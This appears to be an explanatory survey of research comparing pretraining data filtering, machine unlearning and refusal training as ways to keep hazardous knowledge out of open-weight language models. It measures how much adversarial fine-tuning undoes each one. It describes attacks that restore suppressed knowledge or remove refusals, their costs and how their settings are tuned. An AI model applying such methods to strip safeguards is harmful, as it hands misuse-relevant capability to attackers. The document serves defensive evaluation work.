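# How well pretraining data filtering withstands fine-tuning, compared with unlearning

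## Filtering, unlearning and the attacker who can fine-tune

Pretraining data filtering and machine unlearning are two ways to keep a language model from holding knowledge that its developer considers dangerous. Filtering removes selected documents, or selected words within documents, from the training data so the model never learns from them. Unlearning changes an already trained model so it no longer shows the selected knowledge. Refusal training, the most familiar safeguard, teaches a trained model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Interest in all three comes mostly from the worry that a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

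A user typing questions may find the three safeguards hard to tell apart, since each can produce a model that gives no useful answer. The differences appear when someone trains the model further, which anyone with a copy of it can do. Researchers have begun to measure how much further training each safeguard withstands.

### How a language model acquires knowledge

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge collection of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the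 weights slightly to reduce this loss. If the text reads "the pancreas secretes insulin", a model that gave "insulin" a probability of 1% has a loss of about 4.6 on that word, and one that gave it 50% has a loss of about 0.7.

Predicting the last word of that sentence well takes something that works like knowledge of the pancreas. After enough such sentences, the weights encode that knowledge, mixed in with whatever else the same weights do, and no step in training stores it in a labelled place. This is one reason a developer cannot simply delete a model's medical knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, over trillions of tokens, and that removing it afterwards is hard.

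Fine-tuning takes a trained model and continues the same kind of training on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. A hospital might use it to adapt a model to its own records.

The two common forms of fine-tuning are full-parameter, which updates every weight, and low-rank, usually called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, so that a weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* has only a few columns and *A* has the same number of rows. That number is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. Low-rank fine-tuning therefore needs far less memory and runs on hardware that many more people own. An attacker can use either form, and O'Brien,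 Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their models with both in *Deep Ignorance*.

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to restore a removed or suppressed capability. Benign fine-tuning uses data unrelated to that capability, but it can weaken a safeguard even when nobody intends it to.

### What changes when the weights are public

Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests, watch for misuse, block accounts and replace the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight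 model that users download over three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

Publishing a model's weights also removes every safeguard outside the model. Someone running the model on their own computer can leave out a filter that blocks harmful requests, for example. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the user can also change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), analysts have found numerous open-weight models that people had fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

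Tamper resistance is how far a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights or to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. For this reason, EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on the paper *Deep Ignorance*, distinguishes resistance from robustness in a short companion of the same name. It hopes that filtering holds against people who have little high-quality data, but does not expect it to hold against an unlimited amount.

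The attacker in this research is accordingly someone of middling means. This person has the weights, enough computing power to fine-tune them, and some text on the missing subject, but could not pretrain a comparable model from nothing. (Someone who could would have little need of the released one.)

### Three places to intervene

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, try to produce a model that knows no medicine but is otherwise as capable as possible. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) adopt the same task in *DETER*. Medicine is the forget domain, the knowledge the model should lack, and the retain domain is everything it should keep. Biology belongs to the retain domain but is hard to separate from medicine, because so much biological text bears on medicine. A study has to measure both domains for its result to mean anything, since ruining the whole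 model would also eliminate its medical knowledge.

To filter pretraining data, the developer runs a classifier over the training text, scores each document or token for medical content, and removes what scores highest. The developer then pretrains the model on the rest, so the removed text never affects its weights. Some medical knowledge gets in anyway, because classifiers miss things and a biology article may imply a good deal about disease. Rathi and Radford recall an early example in which GPT-2 (2019) was trained on English documents with occasional scraps of French, and its developers could get basic French out of it. Filtering also doesn't specify how the model should respond to medical questions. As Glarou and Jaggi point out, that behaviour emerges from training on everything else. The developer has to choose the filter before pretraining, and if it turns out to be poor, they may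 have to pretrain again from scratch.

Unlearning starts from a model already trained on the medical text. The developer trains it a little further, typically to disrupt its processing of medical text while preserving its processing of other text. For example, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the model's activations on medical text toward a random vector, while circuit breaking makes them orthogonal to what they were before. This takes far less compute than pretraining, and the developer can apply it to a finished model. But the weights may change only slightly, so much of the structure that predicted medical text can survive in suppressed form.

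Refusal training is also fine-tuning, on examples that answer medical requests with a polite refusal. It adjusts the weights until the model is likely to decline such requests. The training objective does not penalize medical knowledge itself, so it gives the model no reason to lose that knowledge. A refusal-trained model may still continue a medical article competently if the text does not look like a request.

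Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model's weights still encode but its normal outputs do not show. A refusal-trained model has plenty of it. An unlearned model may have a lot or a little, depending on the method, and a filtered model should have only what leaked through the filter. An ordinary exam cannot distinguish these cases. On a test with four options per question, a model that never read any medicine and a model whose medical knowledge is intact but blocked can both score about 25%, the same as guessing.

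### Baselines and proxy tests

Researchers usually measure missing knowledge against an unfiltered baseline, which is the same model trained on all the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text, so that each saw as many tokens as the baseline. The architecture and training settings were also identical, so any gap in medical or biological knowledge can only come from the data, apart from chance variation between runs. The baseline's score is also the attacker's target in fine-tuning experiments, because an attacker who brings the altered model up to that score has recovered the knowledge the developer removed.

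These experiments almost always use proxy tests, which measure harmless knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind. The best known is WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of roughly 1,200 expert-written questions on biology that a person would need as background for hazardous work. Other experiments use medicine or a second language, which a classifier can pick out easily and even a small model learns well enough to measure.

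One reason for using proxy knowledge is safety. A research group that trained a model on truly hazardous text to test its defences would have produced the kind of model it was trying to prevent, and could hardly publish its data. EleutherAI says that working with proxy knowledge let it be relatively open about its data and results.

Cost is the other reason for testing on a proxy. Most of these experiments require pretraining many models from scratch, so the models have to be small, and small models are too weak to show dangerous capabilities whatever their training data. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to measure those capabilities directly. Medicine also has existing exams, many research articles and a closely related field, biology, so an experimenter can check how well a method removes medical knowledge without removing knowledge of biology.

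There are two main ways to run a proxy test: ask the model questions and count its correct answers, or compute its average loss on medical articles it has not seen. Loss is useful even for models too small to pass any exam. The two methods may give different results, and multiple-choice scores can mislead because a model can get better at answering such questions without learning the subject.

It is uncertain how far proxy results carry over to real misuse. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, while real misuse may require other abilities, such as working with images or operating tools. Glarou and Jaggi do not claim that their findings on medicine extend to hazardous subjects. Anyone can download millions of medical articles, but an attacker might struggle to assemble good text on a hazardous subject, so the medical results may make the attacker's job look easier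 than it is.

### The central claim

A recurring claim in this research is that teaching a model knowledge it never learned takes more fine-tuning than restoring knowledge that was suppressed. An experiment can test this by measuring C(*M*), the smallest amount of fine-tuning on medical text (in training steps, tokens or computing power) that brings a model *M* to the unfiltered baseline's loss on other medical text. The claim is then that C(filtered) is greater than C(unlearned) when both models have the same architecture and the attacker uses the same data on each. Refusal training needs a different comparison, because a refusal-trained model may already be at or near the baseline's loss, and the attacker only has to remove the refusals.

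The evidence so far mostly suggests that filtering withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning does. O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as safeguards added after training. Rathi and Radford found that their largest filtered models needed 1.5 to 13 times as much fine-tuning as an unlearned model to relearn what had been removed, depending on the filtering method.

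The claim only compares the effort needed to undo filtering with the effort needed to undo unlearning, and both could be trivial for a determined attacker. It concerns knowledge in the weights, so it does not cover a user who pastes a medical textbook into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it holds for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language.

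The most direct evidence against the claim that filtering withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning would be a fair trial in which an unlearned model took at least as long to recover as a filtered one. A model can seem resistant because the attacker chose bad settings, so Rathi and Radford picked, for each model separately, the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) that reached the baseline in the fewest steps. The unlearned model must also have learned the subject before unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data they had already filtered, so their comparison helps show whether unlearning adds anything to filtering but provides little evidence about which is stronger alone.

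A single new unlearning method that matched filtering would also weaken the claim, which would then hold only for the methods of the mid-2020s. Casper and colleagues leave open whether post-training methods face some fundamental limit. Filtering itself would offer little protection if a filtered model with a good grasp of biology needed only a handful of medical articles to catch up. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and Rathi and Radford allow that filtering's benefit might shrink again in models bigger than those they could train.

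A quick recovery by a filtered model would be ambiguous. The filter may have let some medical text through, in which case the model had already learned some medicine and the experiment didn't test the claim. Without independent evidence of what the model had learned before the attack, a defender of filtering could explain away any such result this way.

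## How an attacker's effort is measured

Papers on tamper resistance usually report an attacker's effort in training steps. Steps vary in size, so it is hard to compare a safeguard that survived 10,000 steps with one that failed after 500. The result also depends on when the experimenter stops the attack, which test they use to score it, and how well the attacker chose the settings.

### Steps, examples, tokens and money

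A training step is one update of the weights, based on the average loss over a batch of text sequences. The batch size is the number of sequences in the batch. A run of 3,000 steps with a batch size of 1 processes 3,000 sequences, while a run of 1,000 steps with a batch size of 64 processes 64,000, or about 21 times as many in a third of the steps.

Sequences also differ in length. A sequence might be a one-line question in one experiment and several pages of a journal article in another. Counting tokens solves both problems. Developers also count pretraining in tokens, so we can compare an attack with the training it is meant to make up for.

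A token count includes repeats, however, and attackers often train on the same text several times, in passes called epochs. The number of unique examples shows how much text the attacker had to find. On an obscure subject, finding it could be the hardest part, since another epoch only takes more computing time.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A common estimate is *C* = 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so training on the same text takes ten times as much compute for a model ten times the size. GPU-hours and money are closer to what an attacker has to budget for, but they vary with the hardware, the software and the rental price.

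### One attack in four units

The fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their 6.9-billion-parameter models is a useful example because they published most of the figures for both the attack and the pretraining. The attack took 10,000 steps with a batch size of 16 and a context window (the longest sequence the model processes at once) of 2,048 tokens. With every sequence full, the total would be 10,000 × 16 × 2,048, or about 328 million tokens. The researchers report 305 million, so the average sequence was about 93% full.

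The table compares the attack with pretraining. The published figures were used to calculate the shares, the pretraining steps (the sum of two stages), the attack's operations (using 6*PD*) and its GPU-hours.

| Unit | Attack | Pretraining | Attack as share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 131,130 | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| Operations | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.14 × 10²² | 0.04% |
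| GPU-hours | 34 (H200) | about 15,632 (H100) | 0.2% |

The attack looks like a substantial fraction of pretraining when measured in steps, but it used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens. The difference comes from batch size, since each pretraining step covered about 4.2 million tokens and each attack step about 30,000.

The GPU-hours are rougher. O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, and the table's figure is based on reading this as the time for one run. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a run would cost about $100, whereas the compute contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. The $100 excludes the attack text, which may cost more. The attack made two passes over its data, so it used about 80,000 unique sequences, or roughly 150 million tokens.

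### How large earlier attacks were

O'Brien and colleagues also listed how much fine-tuning ten earlier papers used to draw dual-use biology knowledge (which has both benign and harmful uses) from models with at least a billion parameters. The longest run in each paper ranged from 8 steps (Hu and colleagues, 2024) to 3,000 (Łucki and colleagues, 2024). Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) and Qi and colleagues (2024) used fewer steps than Łucki and colleagues but much larger batches. The last column below is calculated from the others.

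| Paper | Most unique examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Steps × batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The new attack was the largest by every measure except batch size, but the margin varies by measure. It ran twenty times as many steps as Tamirisa's group did, processed 2.5 times as many examples, and used about 1.5 times as many unique ones. These ratios are approximate. Each column gives the maximum from any experiment in a paper, so the largest batch and the longest run may come from different experiments, and examples may differ in length between papers.

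O'Brien and colleagues warn that these budgets may be larger than the attacks needed. Qi's group, for example, continued some runs well after the attack had succeeded. The 3,000 steps in the table therefore do not show that any safeguard lasted that long. O'Brien and colleagues also had no figures for an attack by Wallace and colleagues (2025), who described extensive fine-tuning but did not report its size.

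### Stopping at parity or at a fixed budget

A parity test measures the relearning cost C(*M*), which is the amount of fine-tuning a model needs to match the unfiltered baseline's score. Rathi and Radford ran this kind of test on their medical models. A fixed-budget test gives every model the same amount of fine-tuning and measures each model's score at the end. O'Brien and colleagues did this, though they also plotted scores during fine-tuning.

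A fixed budget is convenient because the experimenter knows in advance how much fine-tuning to run, whereas fine-tuning a resistant model to parity might take a very long time. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses a deliberately small budget, five passes over 50 documents, to see how easily forgotten material comes back. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and claims only to rank the models at that budget.

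If a model is attacked with only one fine-tuning budget and still scores well below the baseline, we can't tell whether its score had levelled off or would have reached the baseline with twice the fine-tuning. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) varied the budget a hundredfold and found that existing unlearning methods became less and less effective as the budget grew, while the paper's own method weakened only slowly.

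Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, show how misleading an early stop can be. They tested facts about invented authors, and included a reference model that had never trained on the facts to be forgotten, much like a perfectly filtered model. They compared it with a model unlearned by RMU and with one unlearned by their own method, which sets selected weights to zero. Their score rises toward 1 as a model reproduces more of the forgotten text. After one pass over the attack data, the RMU model scored 0.46, the pruned model 0.12 and the reference model 0.07. Stopping there would suggest that pruning is almost as good as never having learned the facts. After ten passes, the pruned model had reached 0.75 and the reference model only 0.37. (The pruned model had also started with about a third less general ability, so it was a worse model to begin with.)

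Even with the same budget and test, an attack's result can be reported in several ways. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, attacked models whose accuracy on a cybersecurity test was 57.6% before unlearning. The attack raised one unlearned model from 20.2% to 37.2% and another from 31.7% to 43.3%. The first model gained more, 17.0 points against 11.6, but still finished with a lower score. An attacker cares about the final score, so the gain by itself is a poor measure of resistance. The gain also depends on how far unlearning pushed the model below the 25% expected from guessing.

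*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) rescales recovery to deal with different starting points. If *p*₀ is the score before the attack, *p*ₜ the score after *t* steps and *p*_orig the original model's score, then recovery is

(*p*ₜ − *p*₀) / (*p*_orig − *p*₀),

which is 0 if nothing has come back and 1 at parity. Applied to the two cybersecurity models, the formula gives about 45% for both, so they come out equal even though one gained more points and the other finished higher.

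The same paper averages this recovery over checkpoints at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. The first step therefore counts as much as the last 32, and the average mostly measures how quickly recovery begins. It would be of little use for a filtered model that takes thousands of steps to relearn a subject.

### When a score rises without new knowledge

Both endpoints rely on a test that measures the missing knowledge, and WMDP-Bio measures it imperfectly. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly, about 32% of the test.

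Someone who knows no biology can exploit such patterns, and so can a filtered model. The strongly filtered model answered 49% of those 405 questions correctly and 35% of the others. If fine-tuning made a model better at exploiting the patterns, the gain would look like recovered knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two subsets. The robust multiple-choice subset drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. For the cloze subset, the experimenter presents each question with one possible answer at a time and counts the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, corrected for length, as its choice. The cloze subset leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of options, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, and keeps 1,076.

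The unfiltered baseline scored lower on these subsets, with 43% on the robust subset and 36% on the cloze subset, compared with 53% on the full test. Only about 11 points separate guessing from parity with the baseline on the cloze subset, so small differences need careful interpretation. With 1,076 questions, the binomial standard error of a score near 36% is about 1.5 points.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether their filtered models scored badly because they were less familiar with multiple-choice questions. They trained the baseline and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after using the keyword filter to remove relevant biology. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust subset and the gap between them hardly changed, which suggests that the gap came from missing knowledge. The 2-point gain also suggests that practice with the format accounts for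 a small part of any rise in score.

The effect can be larger on other tests. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors and then tested it on questions about others. The two sets shared no facts, but the model's accuracy on the new questions still rose substantially, presumably because it had learned something about how the questions were worded. Even when the answers to the test questions are absent from the attack data, the experimenter has to rule out this kind of gain.

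Loss on ordinary articles doesn't depend on answer options, and it tracks an attack's progress better than accuracy does because it reflects gains too small to change the model's top answer. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's probability for the correct answer from 5% to 30%, while a wrong answer still has 35%. Accuracy on that question stays at zero, but the loss on the correct answer falls from about 3.0 to 1.2.

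Loss is also an imperfect measure, because a model can predict medical articles better by learning their vocabulary and layout, without learning many medical facts. A model that reaches the baseline's loss therefore might not have recovered all of its knowledge, and an attacker who wants answers may care more about accuracy on difficult questions. A study is more convincing if it reports both loss and accuracy, particularly if the two agree.

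### Weak attacks and tuned attacks

If an attack succeeds in 1,000 steps, the safeguard can withstand at most 1,000 steps, and a better attack might need fewer. A failed attack shows only that the attack didn't work with the settings used. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and think other attacks would probably be more effective against their filtered models.

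An attack's success depends heavily on the learning rate, the size of each update. A rate that is too low barely changes the weights within the budget, and one that is too high damages the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues tried five learning rates over a twentyfold range on their invented-author models. At the lowest rate, the RMU model's score after the attack was 0.05, which looks like excellent resistance, but at four times that rate it was 0.61. The best rate for attacking the pruned model was higher still, so using a single rate for both would have made the attack on one of them weaker than it could have been.

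This is why Rathi and Radford chose the best learning rate for each model separately. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks to be as strong as they could, but they report one learning rate for fine-tuning all their models. Their comparison is therefore somewhat more open to the objection that another rate would have suited the filtered models better.

Chen and colleagues also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates. Three of the five optimizers failed as attacks on every model they tried. They discarded such settings because, if an attack recovers nothing even from a model known to be fragile, its failure is not evidence that a particular model is robust.

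Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the largest systematic attempt among these studies to tune attack settings, in *TamperBench*, a benchmark and toolkit for testing open-weight models. They applied nine attacks to 21 models and searched over 40 combinations of settings for each pair of attack and model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability, because the search could otherwise favour settings that ruined the model. When the settings were tuned without this condition, one model complied with harmful requests, but its general score dropped from 59% to 18%, so its answers might have been of little use.

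Every model failed against at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues then limited an attack to 64 steps and mostly harmless data, to test how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attacker. On one model, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the defence kept the score below 0.82. They also cite a review in which Casper and colleagues write that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred.

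An extensive search for good settings makes the attack stronger but takes more compute. Forty full runs of the 17-hour attack by O'Brien and colleagues would take 680 hours, or about four weeks, on the same two GPUs. A sensible attacker would abandon bad runs early or copy published settings, so the search could add much less time. Papers in this literature usually report the compute for one run and leave out the search.

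*TamperBench* covers safeguards that make a model refuse. Hossain and colleagues say their toolkit could also test models that lack the knowledge in the first place, but they did not test any, so their results cannot show how filtering would fare against the same search.

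## How quickly fine-tuning undoes refusal training and unlearning

Safeguards added after pretraining let a developer respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when choosing the training data. They can also take very little compute. Each unlearning run in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* took 10 to 15 minutes on a machine with three A100 GPUs, or less than one GPU-hour, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,632 GPU-hours for pretraining.

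Unlearning also needs little text. Xiao and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter model using 203 exam questions, each rewritten as three short sentences, whereas a filter has to judge every document in the pretraining corpus. Their best method lowered the model's cybersecurity score to about chance, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic and professional knowledge, fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. These results would make filtering hard to justify if nobody could fine-tune the model afterwards.

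### From refusals to scrambled activations

Refusal training applies the same next-token loss as pretraining to examples of polite refusals. This raises the probability of opening words such as "I can't help with that", which make the rest of the refusal likely to follow. An attacker can train the model in the opposite direction, on examples in which it complies.

RMU leaves the model's answers alone and works on its activations. Let **h**(*t*) be the activation at token *t* in a chosen layer, and **h**ₒ(*t*) the activation that the original model had there. The developer picks a random direction **u** and a number *c* that sets its length, keeps both fixed, and minimises

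*L* = E_forget[ Σₜ ‖**h**(*t*) − *c***u**‖² ] + *α* E_retain[ Σₜ ‖**h**(*t*) − **h**ₒ(*t*)‖² ],

where E stands for an average over texts from the forget domain or the retain domain. The first term falls as activations on forget-domain text approach the random target. If they all reached it, the later layers would receive the same vector for every forget-domain token and could not tell one fact from another. The second term penalises any change on other text, and *α* sets how much that matters. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, *α* was 1,200 and *c* was 6.5.

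Circuit breaking keeps the second term but replaces the random target in the first. Its first term is the cosine of the angle between **h**(*t*) and **h**ₒ(*t*), with negative values set to zero. The cosine starts at 1, because the two vectors are identical, and reaches 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the term no longer affects training. The model then no longer processes the forbidden text as it did before, but the developer hasn't specified how it should process it instead.

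Both objectives depend only on activations, and neither measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. A small change that disrupts how the model processes forget-domain text therefore satisfies them as well as thoroughly erasing the knowledge would.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

Latent adversarial training tries to make such a change harder to reverse. At each step, the training program searches for a small disturbance to the activations that brings the unwanted behaviour back, and then updates the weights so that the safeguard works despite the disturbance. As a formula, the developer minimises over the weights *θ* the worst loss that any disturbance **δ** below a size *ε* can cause:

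min_*θ* max_{‖**δ**‖ ≤ *ε*} *L*(*θ*, **h** + **δ**).

Fine-tuning also shifts activations, so a safeguard that survives the disturbances might survive some fine-tuning. A developer can add this step to RMU or to circuit breaking. The protection is uncertain because *ε* limits the size of the disturbance during training, while an attacker can keep changing the weights until the computing budget runs out.

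TAR, a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It starts with a model that already has a basic safeguard, makes a temporary copy, and fine-tunes the copy on forget-domain text, as an attacker would. It then measures how much forget-domain ability the copy has recovered and adjusts the original model's weights so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats this many times with different simulated attacks. A separate loss term preserves the model's general ability.

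TAR comes closest to optimising for what a developer of open weights needs, because its loss depends on the model's state after an attack. It takes a lot of compute, since each update requires its own short fine-tuning run. The simulated attacks also have to be much shorter than those a determined person could run, so the developer has to hope that resistance to short attacks carries over to longer ones.

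### What fine-tuning did to these methods

Refusal training was the first of the two methods shown to fail under fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers adapt through its servers. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove the model's refusals, for less than $0.20. This is what we would expect if refusal training had left the harmful knowledge in the model.

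RMU was supposed to go deeper than refusal training, but Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on ten examples unrelated to the forget domain and restored most of what had been suppressed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) unlearned a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of them. Xiao and colleagues report that this recovered more than 88% of the accuracy on the other facts.

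Che and colleagues (2025) extended the test to eight methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The methods, all applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, included RMU with and without latent adversarial training, circuit breaking and TAR. The paper concluded that 16 steps of fine-tuning could easily undo state-of-the-art unlearning. Training against simulated attacks had evidently not changed the order of magnitude of the number of steps needed.

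For TAR, that finding conflicted with its developers' tests, in which it had withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues (2024) had already offered an explanation in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They re-examined TAR and another defence and found that modest changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat safeguards that looked durable in the original tests. A defence trained against one family of simulated attacks may have learned to resist little beyond that family.

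### RMU after about sixty steps

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) runs an updated version of the experiment, applying one small fine-tuning attack to models unlearned by eleven methods. The attack makes five passes over 50 documents in batches of four, or about 63 training steps. The table gives results for five of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio and 65.7% on general knowledge, measured on the MMLU subjects outside biology and computer security.

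| Method | WMDP-Bio before → after attack | General knowledge before → after attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 52.9% → 69.4% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| Align-then-unlearn | 69.8% → 70.5% | 65.7% → 66.5% |

The RMU model recovered 99% of the biology score it had lost. Its cybersecurity score rose from 25.9% to 44.1%, compared with 44.2% for the original model. The average gain over the two tests was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was nearly all the model had lost.

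The attack also repaired damage that RMU had done to neighbouring subjects. RMU had lowered accuracy on a small set of permitted biology questions from 77.5% to 60.0%, and on computer security questions from 75.0% to 50.0%. The attack restored both to their original levels. An attacker would therefore end up with a more capable model than the released one, in permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones.

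In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such quick recoveries. They multiplied the activation of each neuron (a single number in the model's activations) by the effect that a small increase in it would have on the probability of the forgotten answer. The product is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. In most of the models they examined, negative contributions grew more than positive ones shrank. The neurons that supported the fact still largely did so, but others now outweighed them, so further training only has to weaken the effect of those other neurons to recover the fact.

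### Models that resist because they are broken

The attack gained nothing against gradient ascent in the table, but in this run gradient ascent had already wrecked the whole model. The method trains the model to predict forget-domain text badly by raising the loss on that text. General-knowledge accuracy fell from 65.7% to 26.8%, barely better than guessing among four options. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose about a thousandfold on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which means the model predicted them far worse.

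The attack failed because 60 steps on 50 documents can't rebuild a language model. It also failed against two related methods that had also reduced accuracy on general knowledge to the level of guessing. A developer who reported only accuracy on the forget domain, before and after the attack, could present any of the three as the most robust method in the study.

Align-then-unlearn shows almost no recovery because it never lowered the model's score, which stayed at 69.8%. Unlearning results depend heavily on the settings. RMU also failed on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.5% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 83.0% after.

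Fine-tuning can sometimes partly reverse even a collapse. On another model, Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent reduced general knowledge from 60.4% to 26.3%, but the small attack raised average accuracy on the two forget-domain tests by 16.5 points, about 55% of what the model had lost on them. A model that seems completely damaged may still have a good deal of structure that fine-tuning can reuse.

A fair test of a post-training method should therefore measure general ability as well as accuracy on the forget domain, both after unlearning and after the attack. RMU lowers forget-domain accuracy and preserves general ability, but the attack restores the accuracy. With gradient ascent, forget-domain accuracy stays low even after the attack, but the model loses general ability.

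### A method that aims at rarely used directions

Xiao and colleagues (May 2026) have the strongest recent claim to pass on all three. They split activations on forget-domain text into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed those components, and fine-tuning quickly reversed the changes, often by more than 90%.

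They derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that an attack of *T* steps reverses along a direction with variance *σ*²:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*bσ*²*T*),

where *b* is a constant. If fine-tuning restores 90% along some direction in 10 steps, it needs 1,000 steps for a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, minor component unlearning, subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts on directions that are slow to recover.

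By this formula alone, the method only delays an attack, and 1,000 steps is a small one. But Xiao and colleagues argue that even a long attack would fail, because minor components mostly encode details peculiar to individual texts, so the updates from different attack texts point in different directions and cancel. Both arguments assume the network is approximately linear around its starting weights, which is reasonable for small changes but harder to defend for a long attack at a high learning rate.

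The table shows their results on Llama-3.1-8B. "MLP breaking" is closely related to circuit breaking and works on the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. The table also includes two older techniques: CIR, which removes common directions from each weight update, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. MMLU scores differ between the two columns because the researchers unlearned each subject separately.

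| Method | Cybersecurity before → after attack | Biology before → after attack | MMLU (cyber / biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 52.8% / 45.5% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8% / 58.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0% / 64.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7% / 64.5% |
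| MLP breaking + CIR + sharpness-aware minimisation | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 65.3% / 64.9% |

These are strong results for post-training methods. After the attack, the minor-components model scored within a few points of guessing in biology, and it had lost less than one point on MMLU. However, most of the improvement over plain MLP breaking comes from CIR. Adding minor components to RMU without CIR lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Sharpness-aware minimisation also did better than minor components on cybersecurity, with a lower score after the attack and a slightly higher MMLU score.

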